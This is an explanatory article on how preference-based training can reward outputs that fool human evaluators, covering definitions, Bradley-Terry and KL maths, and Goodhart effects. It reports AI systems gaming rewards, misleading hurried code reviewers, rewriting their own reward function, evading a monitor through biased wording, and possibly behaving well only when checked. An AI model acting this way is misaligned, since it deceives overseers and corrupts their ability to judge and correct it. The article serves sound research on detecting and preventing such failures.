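# Reward hacking of human evaluators in preference-based optimisation

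## How human judgements are used to steer optimisation

Reward hacking of human evaluators is a failure that can occur when developers improve a system by asking people which of its outputs they prefer. The developers search for outputs that people, or a model trained on people's choices, will score more highly. If the judges make mistakes, the search can settle on outputs that please them but miss the developers' goal. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post by the AI company OpenAI announcing a training method developed with the laboratory DeepMind, shows an early case in which a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp a ball. People had trained it by watching pairs of short videos and picking the one that looked closer to the goal. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

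The search had worked as designed, since it found behaviour that the evaluators preferred. But the evaluators had no way to judge depth, and the researchers fixed this particular case by drawing thick white lines into the scene.

Human judgements are useful because many goals are easier to recognise than to write down. OpenAI, for example, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Its researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand (a formula that turns the robot's movements into a score), but the resulting flip was less elegant. Nobody could have taught the robot by demonstration, because its body is nothing like a human one. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind review of systems that satisfy the literal objective without achieving the intended result, makes the same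 case for human feedback in general. The advantage is at least as large for text, because most people can say which of two answers is more polite or more useful, but few could write the ideal answer themselves.

### From choices to a learned reward

Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and does more of whatever earns reward, can need thousands of hours of experience, which is more than people can watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore trained a second model to predict what people would choose, and the system learned from those predictions. People then had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. This method was used to teach a robot to do a backflip.

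The process started with contractors choosing between two clips, each one or two seconds long, which typically took them three to five seconds. They could also declare a tie, or say they could not tell, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. The researchers asked for comparisons because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them numerically.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, asking people to choose one of four candidate passages. These choices were noisy. On two of the tasks, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labellers on 38% of the sentiment comparisons and 46% of the comparisons of Reddit summaries.

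The next step turns the choices into a score. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a person preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

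If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 raises this to 95%. Scores of 7 and 6 give 73% again, because the difference is still 1. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey of the statistics, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that paired choices can reveal only differences in score.

Training adjusts the scores to make the choices that people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one. The resulting model, called a learned reward and written $R_{\text{learned}}$ here, assigns a number to any output, including outputs that no person has seen. For text, developers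 usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer with one that produces a single number.

The Bradley-Terry formula treats disagreement as random variation around a shared ranking. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so the predicted probability that a person prefers one option never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in score. This allows for occasional slips, but not for cases like the robot hand, where everyone who watched from the same camera was liable to err in the same direction. The formula cannot distinguish a shared mistake from a shared preference, so the fitted score will contain both.

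Once developers have a learned reward, they optimise the system against it, often collecting more human comparisons as the system changes. Christiano and colleagues found that when they gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the system that played the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely. A person shown that volley could have rated it poorly. New comparisons help when the learned reward has mispredicted people's judgements, but they help much less when people would approve of the bad behaviour on seeing it.

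### Two ways to optimise against the score

With language models, optimisation starts from a base model, which here means the model before preference optimisation. Developers have usually already trained this model to imitate good answers written by people. Most work then uses one of two methods.

KL-regularised reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so that high-scoring outputs become more probable, and charges a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a prompt $x$ and possible outputs $y$, it looks for the distribution of outputs $\pi$ that solves

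$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R_{\text{learned}}(x, y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

The first term is the average learned reward. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the new model's distribution has moved from the base model's. It is the average of $\ln(\pi / \pi_{\text{base}})$ over the new model's outputs, measured in nats, and is zero when the two distributions are identical. The number $\beta$ is the optimisation strength. A larger $\beta$ gives the penalty less weight, so the new model can move further from the base model to increase reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this convention. Many other papers, including that of Ziegler and colleagues, multiply the penalty by $\beta$ instead, so a larger $\beta$ means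 weaker optimisation.

The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_{\beta}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta R_{\text{learned}}(x, y)}$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, the method takes the base model's distribution and multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the base model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the learned reward scores them 0 and 1. At $\beta = 1$ the rarer answer rises to 23%. At $\beta = 3$ it reaches 69%, at a distance of about 1 nat from the base model, and at $\beta = 5$ it reaches 94%, at about 2 nats. Real training only approximates this solution, typically with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that moves the model in small, limited steps.

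Ziegler and colleagues had several reasons for the penalty. One was to keep the model's output within the range where the learned reward is still valid. They also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, since their labellers judged only its style.

It is less clear whether the penalty offers any protection beyond limiting how far the model moves from the base model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges so that they could easily check the true score at every point. In their runs, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the base model, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, although they caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

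Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged. The developer draws n outputs from the base model, scores each with the learned reward and keeps the one with the highest score. The number of draws sets the strength of optimisation, as $\beta$ does in KL-regularised training. In the two-answer example, the developer keeps the rarer answer whenever it is drawn at least once, which happens 41% of the time with 5 draws and 65% with 10. Shapira and colleagues describe the general effect as another reweighting, which multiplies each output's probability by $n\,U^{n-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the base model's outputs that score no higher. With 10 draws, an output at the top of the ranking becomes ten times as probable, and one in the middle becomes about fifty times less probable. Best-of-n depends only on how the outputs rank, whereas KL-regularised training also depends on the size of the gaps between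 their scores.

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats, which is exact when no two draws tie. Ten draws give 1.4 nats, a thousand give 5.9, and sixty thousand, the largest number that Gao and colleagues tried, give 10. The divergence grows slowly because every draw still comes from the base model. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from where the previous one ended, and Gao and colleagues found that it needed far more KL divergence for a similar improvement. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under the two methods, and they advise against using it to compare them.

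A more recent alternative, direct preference optimisation, inverts the exact solution above: the ratio of the optimised model's probability for an output to the base model's implies a score for that output, up to a constant that cancels when two outputs are compared. Developers can therefore fit the Bradley-Terry formula to people's choices by adjusting the language model directly, with no separate reward model. Optimisation still puts pressure on the judgements, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in this family of methods too, with GPT-4 judging quality.

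How far it is worth pushing optimisation depends on how many comparisons the learned reward is based on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, replace the penalty with a fixed budget of $K$ nats for movement away from the base model. They find that the gain over the base model that $M$ comparisons can support grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\ln M, K\}}$. Once the budget exceeds roughly $\ln M$, moving further from the base model brings no more improvement and risks making the outputs worse. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra movement. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and learned rewards of three sizes, the square-root law fitted closely for best-of-n and for direct reweighting of the base model's outputs.

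Their judge, like that of Gao and colleagues, was a large reward model. It supplied the comparisons and defined the true score, so by construction it was never wrong. Experiments of this kind can measure how far a learned reward diverges from the judge's score, but not the effects of the judge's own mistakes.

### Three scores for the same output

Describing mistaken judges requires a third score besides the learned reward and the human verdict. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which studies what preference training does to human evaluators, distinguishes these three quantities. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common name for the whole process described so far. In one of the study's tasks, a person has ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a language model correctly solves a given problem. The person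 may write tests and run the program on them.

- The intended objective, $R^*$, is what the developers want, in this case a program that works. The problems come with an average of 34 tests each, written by people without a time limit, and $R^*$ is 1 if the program passes all of them and 0 otherwise.
- Human judgement, $R_{\text{human}}$, is the verdict after ten minutes. In a pilot study the evaluators wrote 2.4 tests per program on average, all of them simple ones.
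- The learned reward, $R_{\text{learned}}$, is an automatic prediction of that verdict, cheap enough to compute for every program that the model writes during training.

Suppose a program sorts short lists correctly but fails on very long ones. An evaluator who tries it on two short lists will approve it, and a model that predicts evaluators' judgements well will score it highly despite the error.

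Even $R^*$ is an approximation here, since a program can pass 34 tests and still contain a bug. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for this task, so they imitated their evaluators by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The correlation between the verdicts and actual correctness was only 0.49. Passing two easy tests therefore predicted human approval better than correctness did, and a model trained on this reward learns to write code that satisfies people who check it hurriedly.

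The Pong volley and the robot hand are different kinds of failure. In Pong, $R_{\text{learned}}$ was high but $R_{\text{human}}$ would have been low, so asking people again could expose the error. With the robot hand, $R_{\text{human}}$ was also high and only $R^*$ was low, so more comparisons from the same camera angle would have reinforced the error. The second kind of failure can also happen without a learned reward, as in interactive search, where a person picks the best candidate in every round.

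Training on human judgements also makes success harder to measure. Developers commonly test a trained model by asking people whether they prefer its outputs to the old ones, and these people often come from the same pool that supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues, who did this themselves, called it "perilous". A good result shows that the model has fitted those people's judgements, but training also rewards exploiting their quirks.

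## What counts as hacking a human evaluator

When the learned reward rates an output above its real worth, the error has two parts:

$$R_{\text{learned}} - R^* = (R_{\text{learned}} - R_{\text{human}}) + (R_{\text{human}} - R^*)$$

The first bracket is the learned reward's error in predicting evaluators' judgements, and the second is the error in those judgements. The sum only makes sense if all three scores share a scale. For programs, $R^*$ is 1 or 0, so $R_{\text{human}}$ can be the probability that an evaluator approves the program, and $R_{\text{learned}}$ the learned reward's prediction of that probability.

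Suppose a broken program has a learned reward of 0.9. If evaluators would approve it only 10% of the time, most of the error is in the first bracket, as with the Pong volley, and optimisation that exploits this gap is reward-model over-optimisation. If they would approve it 90% of the time, all of the error is in the second bracket, as with the robot hand, and exploiting that gap is evaluator hacking.

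Wen and colleagues consider the first kind of failure less harmful, because people who recognise a bad output can refuse to use it. They also expect it to be easier to produce, since training has direct access to the learned reward but not to the judgements people will later make of the outputs. Developers can often catch this kind of failure by reading a few examples. They can miss the second kind this way, because they may make the same mistakes as the evaluators.

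The size of the second gap depends on who is judging. A programmer with a week and a full set of tests would reject the program that a hurried evaluator approves. So evaluator hacking is always relative to a judge with a certain amount of time, knowledge and information.

The two errors can also cancel. If evaluators would approve a broken program but the learned reward happens to give it 0, the total error is zero, and fitting the learned reward more closely to evaluators' choices would increase it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), uses a single "proxy gap" between the true objective and whatever score stands in for it. This gap is enough to describe training that has departed from the true objective, but it doesn't show whether asking evaluators again would help.

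### Why almost every imperfect score is hackable

The first formal definition of reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It compares policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a chatbot, that means the probability of each answer to each prompt. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

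$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, switching from one policy to the other improves one score and worsens the other.

Hackable proxies are very hard to avoid. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies leaves room for small adjustments in every direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies in exactly the same order as the true reward, or if it is useless because it gives them all the same value.

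Even a proxy that ranks every answer correctly can be hacked. Suppose three answers have true scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy scores them 0, 1.5 and 2. A policy that gives the best answer 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time averages 1.2 on both scores. Switching to a policy that always gives the middle answer raises the proxy score to 1.5 but lowers the true score to 1. The middle answer's true score is halfway between the other two, so any proxy that places it elsewhere allows a pair of policies where the proxy prefers the worse one.

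*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the theorem more visually. At any policy, one direction of adjustment raises the true reward fastest, and one direction raises the proxy fastest. Unless these directions are the same, some small adjustment raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues also show that it helps to restrict the choice to a finite list of policies, but not to consider only policies with a nearly maximal proxy score or only policies that are almost free of randomness. Their example is a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, since no switch from one set of rooms to another raises the proxy score while making the owner worse off. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above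 a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Skalse and colleagues prove that, given mild conditions, some useful but simplified proxy exists for any finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original statement, which is that the policies must not all lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action in each situation.

For human evaluators, the two rewards to compare are $R^*$ and $R_{\text{human}}$. The pair is hackable unless approval tracks real quality almost perfectly. This is as true of a careful expert as of a distracted volunteer, so hackability can't be used to distinguish good evaluators from bad ones. It also doesn't determine how training will turn out, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward may never be hacked in practice. Their definition is symmetric, so it also counts behaviour with a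 low proxy score and a high true score. They regard this as much less worrying, because training on the proxy is unlikely to find such behaviour.

### When hacking has happened

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that this definition is too strict to pick out the real cases. They want a definition that excludes scores nobody would have used in the first place. Maximising the negative of the true reward makes things worse, for example, but that is hardly hacking. They also want a threshold for how bad the result has to be. They take both from the base model:

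$$\mathrm{Corr}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(R_{\text{proxy}}, R^*) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad J_{R^*}(\pi) < J_{R^*}(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

The first condition requires the proxy and the true reward to be positively correlated over the base model's behaviour, which is why the proxy looked reasonable. The second requires the optimised policy to get less true reward than the base model.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, but the optimised cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. The penalty for commuting time grew to about 25 times its level under human-like driving.

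Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. From a starting value of 16.4, the median true score fell to 9.2 without any penalty for moving away from the base model, and rose to 16.8 with the best setting of a KL penalty. A reward model again stood in for the true reward, so the experiment didn't involve people making mistakes. They avoided training directly on the larger model's score because they found that enough optimisation could hack that too.

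The definition can be applied to human judges by making $R_{\text{human}}$ the proxy, but it then excludes two cases in which optimisation exploits the evaluators' errors. If training makes answers more convincing without changing their accuracy, the true reward hasn't fallen below the base model's, so the second condition fails. If evaluators share a misconception so strong that they usually prefer the wrong answer, their approval doesn't correlate with the truth, so the first condition fails.

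A broader test is therefore more useful here. Evaluator hacking has occurred if optimisation raises average human approval, average true quality stays level or falls, and the evaluators' errors account for the rise. Researchers can measure the first two conditions wherever they can establish $R^*$ on a sample of outputs. The third is harder to establish, because approval can also rise for good reasons that the chosen measure of $R^*$ omits, such as courtesy. Averages can also hide hacking, since a model may become more accurate overall while developing a behaviour that raises approval only by misleading evaluators. The test then has to be applied to that behaviour separately.

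### Hard cases

Laidlaw and colleagues note that optimising a language model against a learned reward for long enough makes it produce nonsense. The nonsense scores well but readers reject it, so this is reward-model over-optimisation rather than hacking of a human evaluator.

Padded answers are harder to classify, because people may like them. Wang and colleagues cite work by Singhal and colleagues (2023) in which a model's answers grew longer over rounds of training, and explain that raters may take length as a sign of thoroughness. Wen and colleagues list the same work among failures that do not mislead people. The classification depends on what the developers wanted, so they have to decide that before they look at the ratings. If they wanted concise, accurate answers, padding that wins approval and adds nothing is evaluator hacking. If they only wanted readers to feel satisfied, $R^*$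 and $R_{\text{human}}$ are the same and there is no second gap.

A persuasive argument for a true conclusion raises the same problem. In one of Wen and colleagues' tasks, the model chooses an answer to a question and argues for it, and $R^*$ depends only on whether the choice is right. By that standard, a correct answer supported by an invented quotation is a success. If the argument must also be sound, the invented quotation is a hack whenever it helps win approval. The stricter standard seems better wherever people will rely on the reasoning, because an invented quotation could support a false answer just as well. Changing someone's mind with good evidence is not hacking by either standard.

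Raters can also miss ordinary mistakes that the model did not learn through hacking. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted about 30% of the wrong programs they checked from the model before preference training. Such mistakes are evidence of hacking only if optimisation makes the kinds of errors that raters accept more common, or makes wrong outputs easier to accept. The same buggy program could arise with or without hacking, so telling the two apart requires comparing many outputs from before and after optimisation. This comparison concerns the effects of training, even if the harm comes later. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "deployment-time specification gaming" for unintended behaviour that exploits a flawed task description once a model is in use, and notes that this behaviour may often result from reward hacking in training.

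Raters can also make the reverse error and dislike a correct answer. Their dislike can cause a hack, although the correct answer is not one, since its approval is too low rather than too high. Suppose a base model gives an unwelcome correct answer half the time and a welcome wrong answer the other half. If training moves the split to 10% correct and 90% wrong, approval rises and accuracy falls from 50% to 10%.

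Finally, a system might edit its own score. Researchers call this reward tampering, and Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. The models sometimes then rewrote their own reward function, which they had never been trained to do. This happened in less than 1% of cases and under artificial conditions, but further training against gaming did not eliminate it. Tampering raises the recorded score without changing anyone's opinion of the work, so it isn't evaluator hacking unless the system also hides the edit and a person approves the work as a result.

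Other classifications draw this line differently. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) separates exploiting a learned reward from manipulating the environment in which a program runs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly separates flawed rewards from flawed environments, but calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy". Wang and colleagues group "camera-angle hacks" with tampering, because both interfere with the channel through which people observe the system. It seems more useful to classify the robot hand by its effect on the judges. It is evaluator hacking because they watched the video and sincerely preferred the wrong behaviour.

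### Whether misleading people requires intent

None of these classifications depends on what the system was trying to do. Many researchers think selection alone is enough to produce misleading outputs, as in best-of-n sampling. If evaluators miss bugs in tangled programs more often than in tidy ones, keeping the draft they like best will tend to favour tangled programs when all the drafts are wrong, even though the model that wrote them hasn't changed. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduces a small test environment for reward hacking, similarly argues that an imperfect reward and enough optimisation pressure can produce hacking in otherwise well-behaved models.

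Some researchers call the result deception. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) applies the word to behaviour that induces false beliefs and leads to outcomes that serve the system's objectives, whether or not the system has anything like a mental state. Others use the word more narrowly. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a standard view among philosophers is that deceiving someone means intentionally causing a false belief, so accidentally misleading them doesn't count. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false.

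In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) distinguish what they call complex or tactical deception from simpler ways of misleading others. In the simpler cases, a stick insect misleads predators by the shape of its body, and a dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, and so convince its owner that it needs the toilet, without any idea of what the owner believes. A poker player's bluff is tactical deception because the player bases it on what the opponent will think, and would play differently against someone who thought differently.

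A model trained on approval could resemble either the dog or the poker player. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not detect. This could have been a plan to conceal information or a learned habit of describing some people more harshly. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely in such a narrow setting, but say that further investigation is needed to tell.

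An output alone doesn't show whether a model has hacked its evaluator. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny it, although nothing in the program connects the denial to the trade or to the listener. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, draw a warning from ape research. In the 1970s, researchers believed that apes were learning sign language, until one of them, Herb Terrace, recorded every exchange with his chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and he asked whether the animals had merely learned that rapid signing brought food sooner. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to reward hacking.

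Experiments can help by changing what the other party knows. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is visibly sceptical, that suggests a habit. Similarly, a researcher could tell a model that its evaluator will run a full set of tests, and see whether it still writes tangled code. Shkolnikov's experiments with two families of language models gave mixed results. Some behaviour that looked deceptive did not come from the proposed mechanism, but in other cases changing what the recipient knew changed how strongly the model favoured a misleading statement. So we should not assume that language models can only resemble the dog.

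Part of the disagreement is about whose intent is in question. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a test from Ward and colleagues: an agent intended an outcome if it would have chosen differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. By this test, if a model would write tangled code even when its evaluator was certain to approve, it did not write the code to win approval. But training favoured tangled code because people approved of it. If they had approved of everything, their approval would not have favoured tangled code over any other kind. Training can therefore select for misleading people even if the trained model has no intention of misleading anyone.

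Many practical claims do not depend on the answer. Developers can measure whether approval has risen without a matching rise in quality, and can change the training if it has. Smith and colleagues think developers can probably measure and reduce sycophancy, for example, without deciding whether it is deception. The absence of intent does not excuse designers either. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) hold in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems, however unpredictable the systems become.

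The answer matters more for detection. If a model represents the truth internally but outputs something else, a tool that reads its internal activity might expose the difference. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. On their own model, which had learned to mislead evaluators through ordinary preference training, the probe did little better than chance. Perhaps that model did not represent its wrong programs as wrong, which would have left the probe no such difference to detect. But one probe's failure is weak evidence for that, since the probe may have measured the wrong signal.

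Intent also affects how long a remedy will last. If a model has only learned a habit that hurried evaluators reward, better tests should expose the habit, and retraining can then reduce it. A model that tracks what its evaluators believe could adapt to the new tests, or behave well only while it expects someone to check. Developers would then have less reason to trust a low error rate on the new tests.

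## Why strong selection favours misjudged outputs

Selection alone can favour misleading outputs. Suppose a developer uses best-of-n with an evaluator's judgements as the scores. Each output has a true quality $Q$, and the evaluator's judgement is $J = Q + E$, where the error $E$ is independent of quality. $Q$ and $E$ are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The judgements then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest of 100 judgements averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Quality and error have equal variance, so on average each contributes half of this score. The chosen output therefore has an average judged score of about 3.55 but an average true quality of only about 1.77.

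More generally, an output with judgement $J$ has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid J] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}\, J$$

With a worse evaluator, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2, the best of 100 outputs would score 5.6 on average, and only a fifth of that score would reflect real quality. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

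Even so, selecting from more draws keeps improving the chosen output. With the original evaluator, its average quality is 1.09 at 10 draws, 1.77 at 100 and 2.29 at 1,000. Errors like these make the developer overestimate the output's quality, but they never cause stronger selection to lower the average.

### A judge with a blind spot

Quality can fall if the errors are concentrated in particular outputs. Take an evaluator who judges everything exactly, except that 1 output in 1,000 has a fault that makes it look far better than all the others. These faulty outputs have a quality of −3. If any of them turns up among the n draws, the developer will choose it. Otherwise the developer gets the best of n sound outputs, whose average quality is $m_n$. The chance that no faulty output turns up is $0.999^n$, so

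$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}] = 0.999^n\, m_n - 3\,(1 - 0.999^n)$$

| Draws (n) | Chance of at least one faulty output | Average quality if there is none ($m_n$) | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.54 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.51 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 3.24 | −0.7 |

At 1,000 draws, for example, expected quality is 0.368 × 3.24 − 0.632 × 3, or about −0.7. The evaluator's score for the chosen output keeps rising with the number of draws, but expected quality peaks at around 70. Beyond a little over 700 draws, the developer would do better picking an output at random.

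The evaluator with the blind spot does very well on the usual tests. Given random pairs of outputs, it picks the better one 99.8% of the time, compared with 75% for the noisy evaluator. Yet the noisy evaluator does better when choosing from 1,000 draws, where its choices have an average quality of 2.29. Accuracy on typical outputs is a poor guide to accuracy on the highest-scoring ones, which are the only ones strong selection keeps.

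Best-of-n gives the same result however high the faulty outputs score, as long as they rank first. In KL-regularised training, the size of the scoring error also matters, because an output's probability grows exponentially with its score. If the faulty outputs score 10, average quality peaks at about 0.25, at an optimisation strength of around $\beta = 0.35$. By $\beta = 1$, 93% of the model's outputs are faulty and average quality is −2.7. If the faulty outputs score only 5, average quality peaks at almost 0.7.

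### Light and heavy tails

How well a KL penalty protects against large errors depends on how quickly they become rare. An error $X$ is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Normal errors are light-tailed, and the chance of one above 10 standard deviations is less than 1 in $10^{23}$. If the probability of an error above $x$ is instead $x^{-3}$, an error above 10 happens once in 1,000 outputs.

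*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. By rarely producing outputs with enormous errors, a model can earn an average reward as high as you like while staying as close as you like to the base model. With the $x^{-3}$ distribution, the average error is 1.5. If the new model produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs, those errors average 1,500 and raise the overall average to 16.5, at a distance of only 0.15 nats from the base model. Producing errors above 10,000 in 0.1% of outputs gives the same average at 0.02 nats. If the errors are independent of quality, average quality doesn't change.

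Nothing like this can happen when scores are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is $\sigma$, moving $K$ nats from the base model can raise the average score by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Aouad and colleagues obtain this limit by showing that the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$, then choosing the $t$ that minimises this bound. For 0.02 nats, the limit is 0.2 standard deviations.

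Kwa and colleagues also show that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit. A likely reason is that the exact solution to KL-regularised training multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{\beta(Q+E)}$, which is $e^{\beta Q}$ times $e^{\beta E}$. When quality and error are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of quality. With the noisy evaluator, average quality therefore rises to $\beta$, just as it would with a perfect one. The noise only doubles the KL divergence needed to reach that average.

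Kwa and colleagues find much the same difference between light and heavy tails when they replace the KL penalty with a random choice among all outputs that score above a threshold, which is also the idea behind quantilisers. If quality and error are both standard normal, a total score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from 5 of each as from a quality of 0 and an error of 10. If the error follows the $x^{-3}$ distribution, the second combination is about 17,000 times as likely as the first. So a very high score is evidence of high quality when the tails are light, but mostly evidence of a huge error when they are heavy. The heavy-tailed result requires the tail of quality to be sufficiently lighter than the tail of error.

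The positive result is more fragile, because real errors probably depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the evaluator's errors are normally distributed with variance 4 for outputs whose quality is between −1 and 1, and zero for better or worse outputs. The errors average zero at every quality level and are not heavy-tailed. But as the threshold rises, almost all the outputs above it are mediocre ones with large errors. Kwa and colleagues state that average quality tends to 0, but it should tend to 1, because an output at the top of the mediocre range needs a slightly smaller error to pass. In either case, stricter selection does not raise quality without limit.

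The same paper tested two open reward models to see whether their rewards had heavy or light tails. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normal. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found only ones that were very improbable under the chat model. Producing them 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results suggest light tails, though the tests measured the rewards rather than their errors, and a better search might find more high-scoring sequences. The paper concludes that the KL penalty alone can't explain why preference training has worked as well as it has.

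Human verdicts are less open to this failure. An evaluator who can only approve or reject an output can't make an enormous error, and raising the approval rate from 50% to 90% always takes at least 0.37 nats. A learned reward fitted to those verdicts has no such limit. Developers can clip its scores to a fixed range, but this causes errors where extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, for which all losses beyond the limit would score the same. Optimisation can also still exploit a clipped score that ranks faulty outputs first.

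### Objectives that leave something out

An evaluator can also mislead the search even if they judge everything they look at correctly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the case where the objective omits some of the things people care about, and those things compete for resources with the ones it includes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers choose to measure only revenue and engagement quality.

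Suppose the system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total value of 16. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement quality, the two things it measures, total value first rises, reaching 20 when all four are equal at 5. But the measured score can still go up, so the system keeps shifting resources until it has about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality and no diversity or well-being. The measured score has then risen from 2 to 14.1, but total value is also 14.1, less than the initial 16.

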